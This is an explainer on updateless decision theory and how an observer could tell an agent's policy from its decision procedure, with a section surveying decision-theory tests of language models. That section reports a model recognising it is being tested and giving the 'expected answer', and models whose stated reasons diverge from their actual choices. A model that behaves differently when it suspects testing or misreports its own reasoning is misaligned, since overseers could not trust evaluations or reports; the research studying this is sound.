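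*Are Bygones Bygones?* can't distinguish updateless from updateful people if both maximise expected utility. With u as utility, an updateless person would compare 0.25 × 0.8 × u(£14) with 0.25 × u(£8), while an updateful person would compare 0.8 × u(£14) with u(£8). Both would choose the same option, and the prior risk would affect neither choice, because multiplying both values by 0.25 doesn't change which is larger. The experiment's result would therefore be the same if every participant were updateless in this way, so it doesn't count against updatelessness.

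### Adding a predictor

In counterfactual mugging, Omega links the two branches, so even an expected-utility maximiser can reveal her type through her behaviour. Suppose she cares only about expected money, Omega predicts her perfectly, and she learns the rules before the toss. A resolute person plans to pay if the coin lands tails, and does. A naive person makes the same plan but refuses after tails. A sophisticated person knows all along that she will refuse.

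An observer who sees only the tails branch can't tell the naive person from the sophisticated one, since both keep their money. The observer could distinguish them before the toss by offering to sell them a way to bind themselves to pay after tails. A sophisticated person would pay up to $4,950 for it, because Omega will otherwise foresee her refusal and pay her nothing after heads. A naive person expects to pay after tails anyway, so she sees no need to buy it.

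The experiments on lost branches don't show which of these people a given participant would be. A participant who is resolute about dividing €40 still cares about the lost branch because it affects the weights she gives to outcomes, and she might see no reason to give Omega $100. An expected-utility maximiser who appears indifferent to lost branches in those experiments might pay.

Random assignment could still help if experimenters had a predictor that participants trusted. They could run the earlier prize test on groups of people instead of copies, randomly varying the prize each person would have received on heads. This could show that the lost branch affects some people's choices, but an observer would not know which people who paid at a larger prize would have refused at a smaller one.

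## What do tests of language models show?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, should be easier to study than people because an experimenter can restart one repeatedly with different inputs. Most tests so far have only described a problem in a few sentences and asked the model what it, or some imaginary agent, should do. These tests are roughly the strategy method without payment, since nobody tosses a coin, no predictor acts on a forecast, and the model gains or loses nothing by its answer.

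### A benchmark for Newcomb-like problems

The standard test is DTBench, which the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks, it has 537 multiple-choice questions about situations where an agent's decision is evidence of what similar agents do. Of these, 407 are capability questions, which have correct answers, such as what CDT would recommend in a given case. Random guessing scores 40 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent correctly, as Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*.

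The other 130 questions concern attitudes and have no agreed answers. A typical question is whether to take one box or two. Graders can mark an answer as agreeing with EDT only, with CDT only, with both or with neither. The last column of this table shows how graders would mark an updateless agent's answers to some familiar problems.

| Problem | CDT | Updateful EDT | FDT and updateless theories | Grade for the updateless answer |
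|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, opaque box | Take both | Take B alone | Take B alone | EDT only |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | EDT only |
| The termite letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | CDT only |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay | Neither |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Neither |

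On a test that scores agreement with EDT, an updateless agent therefore loses points in the last three rows, just as a CDT agent does in the first two. Two models with the same score could have quite different policies.

DTBench includes a few questions of the kind in the last three rows, as one of its makers explains in a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The makers tentatively plan to measure updatelessness separately, mainly by writing more of these questions. In one run, Opus 4.7 disagreed with EDT on eight questions, two of them because of updatelessness. Cooper later counted 17 questions where the model did not fully agree with EDT, of which again only two separated updateful EDT from updateless theories.

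Cooper left out 16 further questions where the answer depends on something besides decision theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's agent will learn to behave more as CDT recommends, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. "No" counts as the CDT answer, but someone could give it without preferring CDT.

Two questions are very little evidence, and the makers' example is a blackmail problem like the termite letter, where CDT also recommends refusing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports more cases. In 102 transcripts, Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT against CDT, and it chose their answer every time. In the other 12 it concluded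 that FDT agreed with CDT against EDT, and it chose FDT's answer ten times.

Anthropic suggests that the model's tendency may be better described as agreement with FDT than with EDT, but notes that no expert has labelled what FDT recommends on these questions. The suggestion seems right for these transcripts. But the two groups account for all 102 of them, so in none did Mythos 5 conclude that FDT disagreed with both of the other theories. The count therefore includes no example like that of an agent whom Omega has just asked for $100, where FDT does disagree with both.

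The model may also know the answers from its reading. In one transcript, an agent has received a letter like the termite owner's, but it concerns a $150 million scandal instead of termites and demands $100 million. Mythos 5 identifies the problem, names Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalls that they recommend refusing, and writes "The expected answer: No." Anthropic says that awareness of being tested may have contributed. We can't infer from this answer what the model would do if it actually received such a letter.

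Models that do better on the capability questions also tend to agree more with EDT. Anthropic found this in its own models, where both scores also rise when a model puts more effort into reasoning. The correlation is 0.97 across Anthropic's models and 0.55 across OpenAI's. Nobody has established why capability and agreement with EDT are correlated. Since EDT and FDT give the same answer to nearly all the questions, the trend could equally be towards FDT.

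### Training a model to defect against copies

In August 2026, researchers showed that training can shift these attitudes. They trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. In a sample from the start of training, two vendors must each hold or slash a price. Kimi reasons at length that the other vendor will produce the same output, and holds its price.

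The training method, a form of reinforcement learning, works against this reasoning. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and graded every answer by the points it would earn, on average, against the other 15. If k of the 16 cooperate, the grades are:

Cooperator: (2k − 17) / 15

Defector: 2k / 15

A defector's grade is therefore always 17/15 higher, whatever k is. With 12 cooperators, for example, each cooperator gets about 0.47 and each defector gets 1.6. The average is 0.75, so training makes cooperation less likely and defection more likely. This continues even though a group of all cooperators averages 1 and a group of all defectors averages 0. Bell and colleagues' learner came to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem in much the same way, because it compared actions while its overall policy stayed fixed.

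Training converged after 70 steps and also changed Kimi's answers to questions outside the game. Across 1,000 samples, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. Its other answers mostly favoured FDT or updateless theories over plain EDT. Asked the same question, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT 100 times out of 100. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of Kimi's answers moved from "EDT only" to "CDT only" and 2 moved the other way. The net change was about 32 per cent of the answers that had agreed with EDT alone before training.

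These figures measure movement between the first two theories in the table. If training had also stopped Kimi from paying Omega after tails, the grade for that answer would have moved from "neither" to "both". The researchers mention no such move, but with so few questions of this kind, they had little chance of seeing one. It is also uncertain whether defecting in this game is a sign of CDT. One reader who generally prefers FDT thought that FDT should probably recommend defecting here.

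Small changes of wording could hide the new attitude entirely. Kimi answered yes in 0 of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 afterwards when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it answered yes in 0 of 20 samples both times, so an observer who asked only this question would have concluded that training had changed nothing. LessWrong's users mostly recommend cooperating, so Kimi's two answers after training are inconsistent. Its written reasoning seems to lead it to the LessWrong view once the site is mentioned.

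The researchers chose their set-up to make the effect easy to produce, and they think companies are very unlikely to train on games this direct. They also note that developers might easily use further training to override any drift towards CDT.

### One box, until the prize shrinks

A small survey from early 2026 asked seven models from seven companies for their personal answers to Newcomb's problem. All seven took one box. (In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, the largest group, about 39 per cent, took both.) The surveyor then cut the large prize from $1,000,000 to $1,001. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to both boxes, four others still took one, and Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer when asked again.

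The surveyor took switching as a sign that a model had not been reasoning from principle. The arithmetic suggests otherwise. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, an EDT agent now compares

Box B alone: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

and takes both. FDT gives the same verdict. Taking one box is better only if the predictor's accuracy is above 2,001/2,002, or about 99.95 per cent. DeepSeek did this calculation and switched. Grok 4 reached the same two figures and still took one box, which neither EDT nor CDT recommends at that accuracy. The original question didn't say how accurate the predictor was, however, so a model that assumed a perfect one could consistently have stayed with one box.

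Varying the prize was a good idea, and it resembles the test proposed earlier for Omega's coin. But here the model could still win the prize that changed. Its response shows how it weighs evidence about the contents of box B, and an updateful EDT agent would respond the same way as an updateless one.

The surveyor also asked about the smoking lesion problem, in which a gene causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself does no harm. CDT and FDT recommend smoking to someone who enjoys it. On a simple reading, EDT advises against it because smoking is evidence of the gene. All six models that answered chose to smoke. The combination of smoking and taking one box looks like FDT, and *Opus 4.7 Part 1* credits Yudkowsky with suggesting this kind of cross-check between problems. Defenders of EDT reply that their theory also permits smoking in realistic versions of the problem,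 since a person who already feels the urge learns nothing more about her genes by smoking. For that reason, DTBench has very few questions of this type.

The survey was informal, with only a handful of conversations per model, some of them in accounts that may have stored the user's preferences. Another informal test suggests that framing can change a model's answer. Claude Fable took both boxes under the default wording but only one when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers. Yet in the Kimi researchers' test, Fable 5 always named FDT, which recommends taking one box, as the correct theory. The theory a model favours apparently doesn't reliably predict its answer, even on that theory's best-known problem.

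### How similar is the other player?

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, came closer to recording a policy. They had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and gave each one a score for how similar the other player was to it, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. Each score is a separate decision point, and they sampled every model ten times at each. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

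Six of the nine models, including Kimi K2.6 in its ordinary form, defected at a score of 0 and cooperated more as the score rose, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and GPT-4o mixed its choices throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80 per cent, where it did so 70 per cent of the time, then cooperated less as the score rose further until it always defected. Its choices at 80 per cent alone would not have predicted that it defects against an identical partner. With only ten samples, a model that cooperates every time might still have a true cooperation rate as low as 69 per cent.

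In their written reasoning, many models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. They still had to decide what the other player would do otherwise. Most assumed it would defect, and a few assumed it would do the opposite of whatever they did. This matters a good deal. Take the payoffs from the Kimi experiment and let b be the similarity score:

| If the other player doesn't match, it will | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperate if |
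|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 2b − 1 | 0 | b is above 50% |
| Do the opposite | 2b − 1 | 2 − 2b | b is above 75% |

Two models could therefore reason in the same evidential style, receive the same score of 60 per cent, and choose differently.

Kundu and colleagues build a theory of equilibrium on the same idea. A strategy that all players share is stable if no player would gain by switching, assuming that each other player makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise stays put. At b = 0 this is Nash equilibrium. At b = 1 a shared strategy is stable only if it is the best one for everyone. For the payoffs above, mutual cooperation is stable when b is at least 50 per cent.

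Some results are hard to explain as careful reasoning of any kind. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku responded to scores that were random noise. Three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Some cooperated much less when the prompt described the score as measuring differences instead of similarities.

Where cooperation does follow the score, that is evidence against CDT as a description of the model's behaviour, but not evidence for or against updatelessness. The score is information about the game the model is actually playing, and no branch has been ruled out by the time the model chooses, so an updateful EDT agent would use the score as readily as an updateless agent.

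### Do models know why they choose?

An observer might simply ask a model what its policy is and why. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested how well such reports match behaviour, using medical cases where a model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. They first asked each model for p, its probability that the patient was ill. The expected cost of each option is then:

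- c_FP × (1 − p) for diagnosing the illness, where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm
- c_FN × p for ruling it out, where c_FN is the cost of missing a real illness
- c_defer for deferring

If a model can't defer and thinks a missed illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm, it should diagnose the illness whenever p, the probability of illness, is above 1/11. The researchers asked the models to rate how bad each outcome was relative to the others, and separately estimated the ratings that best explained their choices. They then checked how often each set of ratings predicted what a model did.

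| Model | Choices that fit its stated costs | Choices that fit the estimated costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% |

Picking one of the three options at random would match a third of the choices, so GPT-5's description of itself with minimal reasoning did worse than chance. The estimated costs have an advantage because they come from the choices they are meant to explain, but the estimate adjusts only two cost ratios, so this can hardly account for gaps of 30 points or more. Asking for the costs in a specific case instead of in general made little difference for most models. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may describe their own choices more accurately.

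Other researchers found a similar pattern when language models chose between two options with graded attributes. A statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted new ones well, but the language models' reports of which attribute had mattered most only sometimes matched the attribute that best explained their choices.

These results mostly concern models' reasons, and therefore their decision procedures. A model could misreport how it weighs costs and still forecast correctly that it would pay Omega $100. None of these studies tests such forecasts. They could still be wrong, because "Would you pay if the coin landed tails?" and "The coin has landed tails, please pay" are different inputs, and a policy can contain a different output for each. People's plans and actions sometimes differ too, but this is easy to check in a model because an experimenter can put the question to one run and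 the demand to another.

A researcher should ask for a model's policy and its choice in separate runs. When Yamin and colleagues added a model's own earlier probability to the prompt, the model deferred less and its estimated costs changed substantially. Stating its policy on Omega's coin may likewise change what a model then chooses.

The same doubt applies to the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Kundu and colleagues used another language model to classify this reasoning and found that arguments from shared reasoning became more common as the similarity score rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of samples. Because the written reasons changed along with the choices, the two are more likely to be connected, but this does not show that the written argument produced the choice.

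### The missing test

None of these studies tells a model that Omega's coin has landed tails, asks it to hand over $100 and varies the prize it would have received on heads. None reports how often a model gives up the money after seeing a full transparent box, or after reaching the city with a debt to the driver. DTBench's few questions come nearest, but the published counts don't give separate results for counterfactual mugging or the hitchhiker. The Newcomb survey names Parfit's hitchhiker as a next step. Other researchers may have run such tests, but the evidence above doesn't show how often any model pays on the losing side.

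The test would not be hard to build. Published versions of counterfactual mugging nearly always use $100 and $10,000, so a model trained on them can give the updateless answer, which is to pay, from memory. Changing the prize to $50 would catch a model relying on memory, because an updateless agent would then refuse to pay. An unfamiliar story without Omega would also help. Since a model has no obvious use for money of its own, the $100 could come from a budget it manages for someone else.

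The experimenter could even supply a real predictor by running the model once on the tails prompt before the toss, then paying the prize X on heads only if the model paid in that run. If the model pays with probability p each time, its policy is worth p × (0.5X − $50) before the toss. The threshold for X is therefore still $100, even though nobody can perfectly predict a model that answers partly at random. As before, though, a model that suspects it is in the trial run has a reason to pay even if it is updateful.

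## If the whole policy were known, would it show that the agent is updateless?

Suppose an observer knew that an agent would pay Omega $100 after tails. The agent has only one choice to make in Nesov's problem, so the observer would know its whole policy but not why it pays. Copies, repeated trials and stated plans mostly help an observer infer a policy from a history. Inferring a decision procedure from that policy is a separate step, and it can fail even when the whole policy is known.

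### Four ways to arrive at the same payment

At least four procedures lead to the payment:

- An updateless optimiser compares the two policies by its beliefs from before the toss, finds that paying is worth $4,950 and refusing nothing, and pays.
- A CDT agent foresees that it may meet Omega and rewrites its own program so that it will pay. A developer who trains an agent to pay gets much the same result.
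- Another CDT agent suspects that it is a simulation Omega is running after heads. It pays in order to cause the real agent to receive $10,000.
- A table of stored answers has the entry "pay" next to "Omega asks for $100 after tails". The agent looks it up and calculates nothing.

These procedures can turn into one another. McAllister pointed out that an updateless algorithm that remembers its best mapping never has to calculate expected utility again. From then on it is a table, and only its history distinguishes it from a table that someone filled in by guesswork. So an observer who asks whether an agent "is updateless" has to decide whether they mean what it computes now or how it came to have its policy.

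### A causal reasoner inside the forecast

A CDT agent that suspects it is a simulation complicated the tests with copies discussed earlier. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study how far its reasoning extends. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is the predictor's simulation. If it is, taking only box B causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If it isn't, taking only box B costs $1,000. Taking only box B is then better in expectation by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, even for an agent that cares only about what its act causes.

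If the predictor is right only 75 per cent of the time, the agent can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or fill box B at random. The agent might then be the simulation, or the real agent after either a simulation or a random filling. Cooper and colleagues use a rule called generalised thirding, which gives each position a probability proportional to how often it is expected to occur. Here each gets one third, and taking one box is better by about $332,667. Under the same rule, an agent that Omega asks for $100 thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated. As in the earlier test, it therefore pays at the same prizes as an updateless agent.

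Other cases are harder to translate into simulations. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p, and its twin cooperates with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. The agent can model the twin as running three simulations of it and, five times out of six, doing what most of them do. An exact translation like this exists only if the twin's probabilities are polynomials in the agent's probabilities that can be written without negative coefficients. For other continuous relationships, the agent can approximate the twin's behaviour ever more closely by using more simulations. If the relationship is differentiable, it can instead use a model that is accurate only for small changes to its policy. The paper's most general method, "generalised generalised thirding", uses no simulations. Under this method, the agent gives more probability to being in a position the more strongly behaviour there responds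 to its policy.

Apart from the approximations, these methods all lead to the same condition. Let V(π) be the expected utility of policy π, judged in advance. A CDT agent with the right beliefs about its position can settle on π if and only if

∂V(π) / ∂π(a) ≤ 0 for every action a

A policy passes the test if no small shift towards any action would raise V. The policy that is best in advance always passes, but others may pass too. In one of the paper's examples with a twin, cooperating about 88 per cent of the time is best in advance. Always defecting also passes, and so does cooperating about 36 per cent of the time, which is the worst policy available.

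The condition also explains why the earlier test with two simulations works. If Omega runs two simulations after heads and gives the prize X only if both pay, a policy of paying with probability p has an expected value of 0.5Xp² − $50p. When X is $10,000, always paying is the best policy and meets the condition. Refusing also meets it, because an agent that expects the other simulation to refuse gains nothing by paying. When X is $75, always paying still meets the condition, although refusing is the better policy. This kind of CDT agent could therefore pay or refuse at either prize, whereas an updateless agent would pay at $10,000 and refuse at $75.

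When an agent can make several observations, the condition applies to each one separately. This brings back the flaw in Dai's first version of updateless decision theory, because an agent can again end up with only $10 in the coin game that revealed the flaw.

All these methods require the other party's behaviour to change continuously with the agent's policy. A predictor who fills box B only for agents certain to take it alone violates this requirement, because she treats a 99.9 per cent chance very differently from certainty. Cooper and colleagues prove that if such jumps are allowed, there is at least one problem where CDT cannot settle on the uniquely best policy, given two modest restrictions on the agent's beliefs. The agent must give some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a position that could not occur. An observer who knew that an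 agent had the best policy in that problem could conclude from the policy alone that it was not a CDT agent with such beliefs.

### Commitments to a past self

An agent that has committed itself can be even harder to tell from an updateless one. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied suggests treating updateless recommendations as commitments to one's past self rather than claims about which act is rational. Schmied proposes making a single "great commitment" now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. A woman who has made this commitment pays Omega because she would have wanted to be committed before the toss, even if she thinks paying is irrational.

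The commitment might have limits. Schmied tests it on a version of MacAskill's Bomb case, in which a person must take one of two boxes and can see a live bomb in the left one. Taking the left box means burning to death, while the right box holds a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the live bomb in the left box only because she predicted that the person would choose the right one. Judged in advance, choosing the left box is the better policy unless death is more than about a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning.

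Schmied says it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep the commitment at such stakes. An observer could not settle it with this case, because a person who would take the left box almost never sees a bomb in it. Someone who takes the right box may have failed to keep the commitment, or may think burning to death is bad enough to justify that choice.

Philosophers also disagree about how a rational person keeps a commitment. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments for resoluteness. Some defend not reconsidering a plan, while others defend a way of deliberating that is beneficial overall, even when it leads someone to act against her present preferences. Either approach could lead a person to pay Omega. An observer might tell them apart by giving her a reason to reconsider, since someone who pays only because she hasn't reconsidered might then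 refuse.

The date of the commitment could also matter. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes a CDT agent that writes the code for a successor it expects to face Newcomb's problem. If the predictor will read the finished code, the agent has a reason to make the successor take one box. If the predictor made her forecast before the code existed, nothing the agent writes can affect that forecast, so the agent makes the successor take both boxes. An agent that had always followed FDT would take one box in either case, as long as the forecast depended on the output of its decision function.

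Schmied accepts that a predictor with a detailed enough model of someone's earlier self could in principle distinguish the great commitment from FDT, but thinks that humans face practically no such predictors. For a computer program, an experimenter could create such a predictor by basing its forecast on a copy of the program saved before the commitment. Schmied does not fully endorse the commitment reading. The sequence *Decision theory and metaphysics* starts from this reading and argues that the full view also needs metaphysical claims.

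### What could tell the procedures apart?

The table shows what each of the four agents does when Omega asks for $100 after tails. The prize is $10,000 except in the second row. The CDT agent in the third column rewrote itself last week to follow whichever policy would have the best effects from then on. The CDT agent in the fourth column thinks it may be a simulation, but only if Omega runs simulations.

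| Situation | Updateless optimiser | CDT agent that rewrote itself | CDT agent that suspects a simulation | Stored answer "pay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega forecasts today, by simulation | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| The same, with a prize of $50 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Omega made its forecast two weeks ago, by simulation | Pays | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Omega forecasts today, by proving what the code will do | Pays | Pays | Refuses | Pays |

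Each agent has a different column, so these four situations are enough to tell them apart. They work by revealing more of each agent's policy, but they don't reveal the procedure behind it, so they wouldn't distinguish a more elaborate rival from the updateless agent. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might treat any accurate forecast as something it could be, even if no simulation takes place. Such an agent would also pay in the bottom row, so its column would match the updateless one. The observer would then need another problem, such as the one with two simulations, and even there the agent might happen to settle on the updateless policy.

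Unfamiliar problems are the best test of whether an agent is using stored answers. An agent that has no entries for ten new yes-or-no problems and guesses will match the updateless answer on all ten only about once in 1,024 attempts. A table of answers also becomes implausibly large as histories get longer. The agent that receives one of two signals a day needs 2,046 entries for ten days, but about 2.5 × 10^30 for a hundred. If it responds sensibly to long histories chosen at random, it must be calculating something, though it could still be calculating as a CDT agent that rewrote itself would.

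When the code is simple, reading the program can show whether the agent is updateless. An observer can tell a search over policies from a list of answers, and can check whether the program sets the probability of heads to zero after seeing tails. But the code may not show where its rules came from. A programmer who had worked out the updateless policy on paper could write a program that simply pays. The weights of a neural network are also part of a program, and an observer can have all of them without knowing what calculation they perform.

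An agent's written reasoning is easier to understand, but less reliable. An agent that pays and writes down the calculation that gives $4,950 can produce the updateless argument, but it may have learned that argument separately from the habit of paying. Training an agent to pay might also teach it to give updateless reasons, much as the training in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* changed the theory that the model favoured. An observer could alter a step in the reasoning, such as by changing the prize from $10,000 to $50, and see whether the agent then refuses. If it does, the written calculation affects the choice, though other things may affect it too.

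An observer could in principle intervene on internal states in the same way, by finding a state that represents the prize on heads and altering it while the agent faces tails. If the agent then stops paying, its choice depends on the prize, which rules out a table that ignores it. But the CDT agent that suspects a simulation uses the prize too. The observer would also have to find out whether the agent multiplies the prize by the original chance of heads or by the chance that it is a simulation. In Nesov's problem both may be one half, but changing the number of simulations would make them differ.

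### Which function does a machine compute?

Looking inside an agent helps only if there is a fact about what its machinery computes. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that there is no such fact until someone interprets the machine's inputs and outputs. The example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, ours shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336. If the sign means "negative" abroad, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then negates it. If it means "positive", both calculators compute the sum and differ only in notation.

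This is a serious problem for FDT because an agent following it must consider every place where its function is computed. MacAskill adds that on most accounts of computation, one physical process runs many algorithms at once. Some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm, and the agent would then have to suppose that the economy changes whenever its own output does.

The objection is weaker against attributing a policy than against attributing a procedure. Paying Omega means handing over $100, and relabelling the agent's outputs doesn't change who has the money afterwards. To attribute a procedure, an observer has to say which internal states represent the coin, the prize and the probabilities. With enough freedom in that choice, someone could interpret almost any complicated machine as an updateless optimiser. The interventions described above limit this freedom.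 If a state represents the prize, altering it should change the agent's choice as the supposed calculation implies, across many different problems. Several interpretations may still pass this test, but it will rule out most arbitrary ones.

Defenders of FDT have tried to avoid the objection. A 2026 proposal, pragmatic FDT, counts two functions as equivalent if relabelling their inputs and outputs turns one into the other, without trying to define when two algorithms are really the same. The two calculators are equivalent because adding or removing a minus sign is enough. The relabelling needn't cover every input, but the agent must be able to establish that it holds and to gain by acting on it. Nobody has found a relabelling between a person's brain and the US economy that meets these conditions, so the agent ignores the economy. If it finds no usable relabelling, it follows CDT.

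Pragmatic FDT also accepts that a small change in the predictor can reverse the recommendation, a result MacAskill considers implausible. Suppose the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. The agent's decision doesn't affect its nationality, so it takes both boxes. If the predictor instead simulates the agent, the agent takes one box. If the agent can also tell when it is being simulated, it takes one box in the simulation and both in reality.

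This reasonably answers what an agent should do, at least when it can recognise the useful relabellings, but it does not help an observer identify the agent's procedure. In Nesov's problem, the four agents give the same output for the same input, so they are equivalent without any relabelling. Agents that follow pragmatic FDT are also hard to recognise, because one may take both boxes after failing to find a relabelling, and a CDT agent would take both without looking for one.

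Another proposal turns FDT into a search over programs. The environment is a program that takes a policy as its input and returns a utility, and the agent chooses the policy for which the result is highest:

Policy* = argmax Env(Policy)

In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical twin, the environment runs the policy twice, once for each player. If mutual cooperation is worth 10 and mutual defection −5, the search picks cooperation. The agent no longer has to make the impossible supposition that Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, treats as a central challenge for FDT. (Schwarz's alternative, supposing that one is a certain kind of agent, has the same advantage.)

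But someone still has to write the environment program. The programmer could have the twin run the agent's policy, or give the twin a separate function that always cooperates. If the agent cooperates, both versions return 10. If it defects, the first returns −5 and the second returns 20, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. The search therefore recommends cooperating in the first version and defecting in the second, and someone who only watches the two players cooperate can't tell which version is right. MacAskill's question about whether two things compute the same function is now a question about how to write the environment.

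The formula also defines the best policy without specifying how an agent must find it. An agent could search through every policy, remember an earlier search or have the right answer in a table by luck. Like pragmatic FDT, the proposal may save the theory's advice, but we would need other evidence to tell which procedure an agent uses.

### When the difference matters

The policy is enough to tell whether an agent will pay $100 in Nesov's exact problem. The procedure matters when something changes. If an updateless optimiser's prior turns out to have favoured No-mega, its designers can correct the prior and it will work out a new policy. A table will keep giving its old answer until someone changes the entry. A CDT agent that rewrote itself may have made its current policy impossible for its designers to change.

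Other agents may also respond to the program itself. AXRP's *49* (2026), an interview with Oesterheld, covers games between programs that can read one another's source code. In an early version, a program cooperated only with an exact copy of itself, so it would defect against an agent with the same policy but different code. Later programs simulate their opponents or prove facts about them, so they can cooperate despite differences in code that don't affect behaviour.

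Agents with similar decision theories can choose differently on a new problem. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* considers games where an agent and its deterministic copy learn their roles only after the copying. The post argues that an agent following FDT as published takes its role as given, while an updateless agent chooses as it would have wanted to before the roles were assigned. An update to the post adds that the argument may not apply to the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer. An observer who had tested two such agents only on Newcomb's problem would have seen them make the same choice every time, with no sign that they would choose differently in these games.
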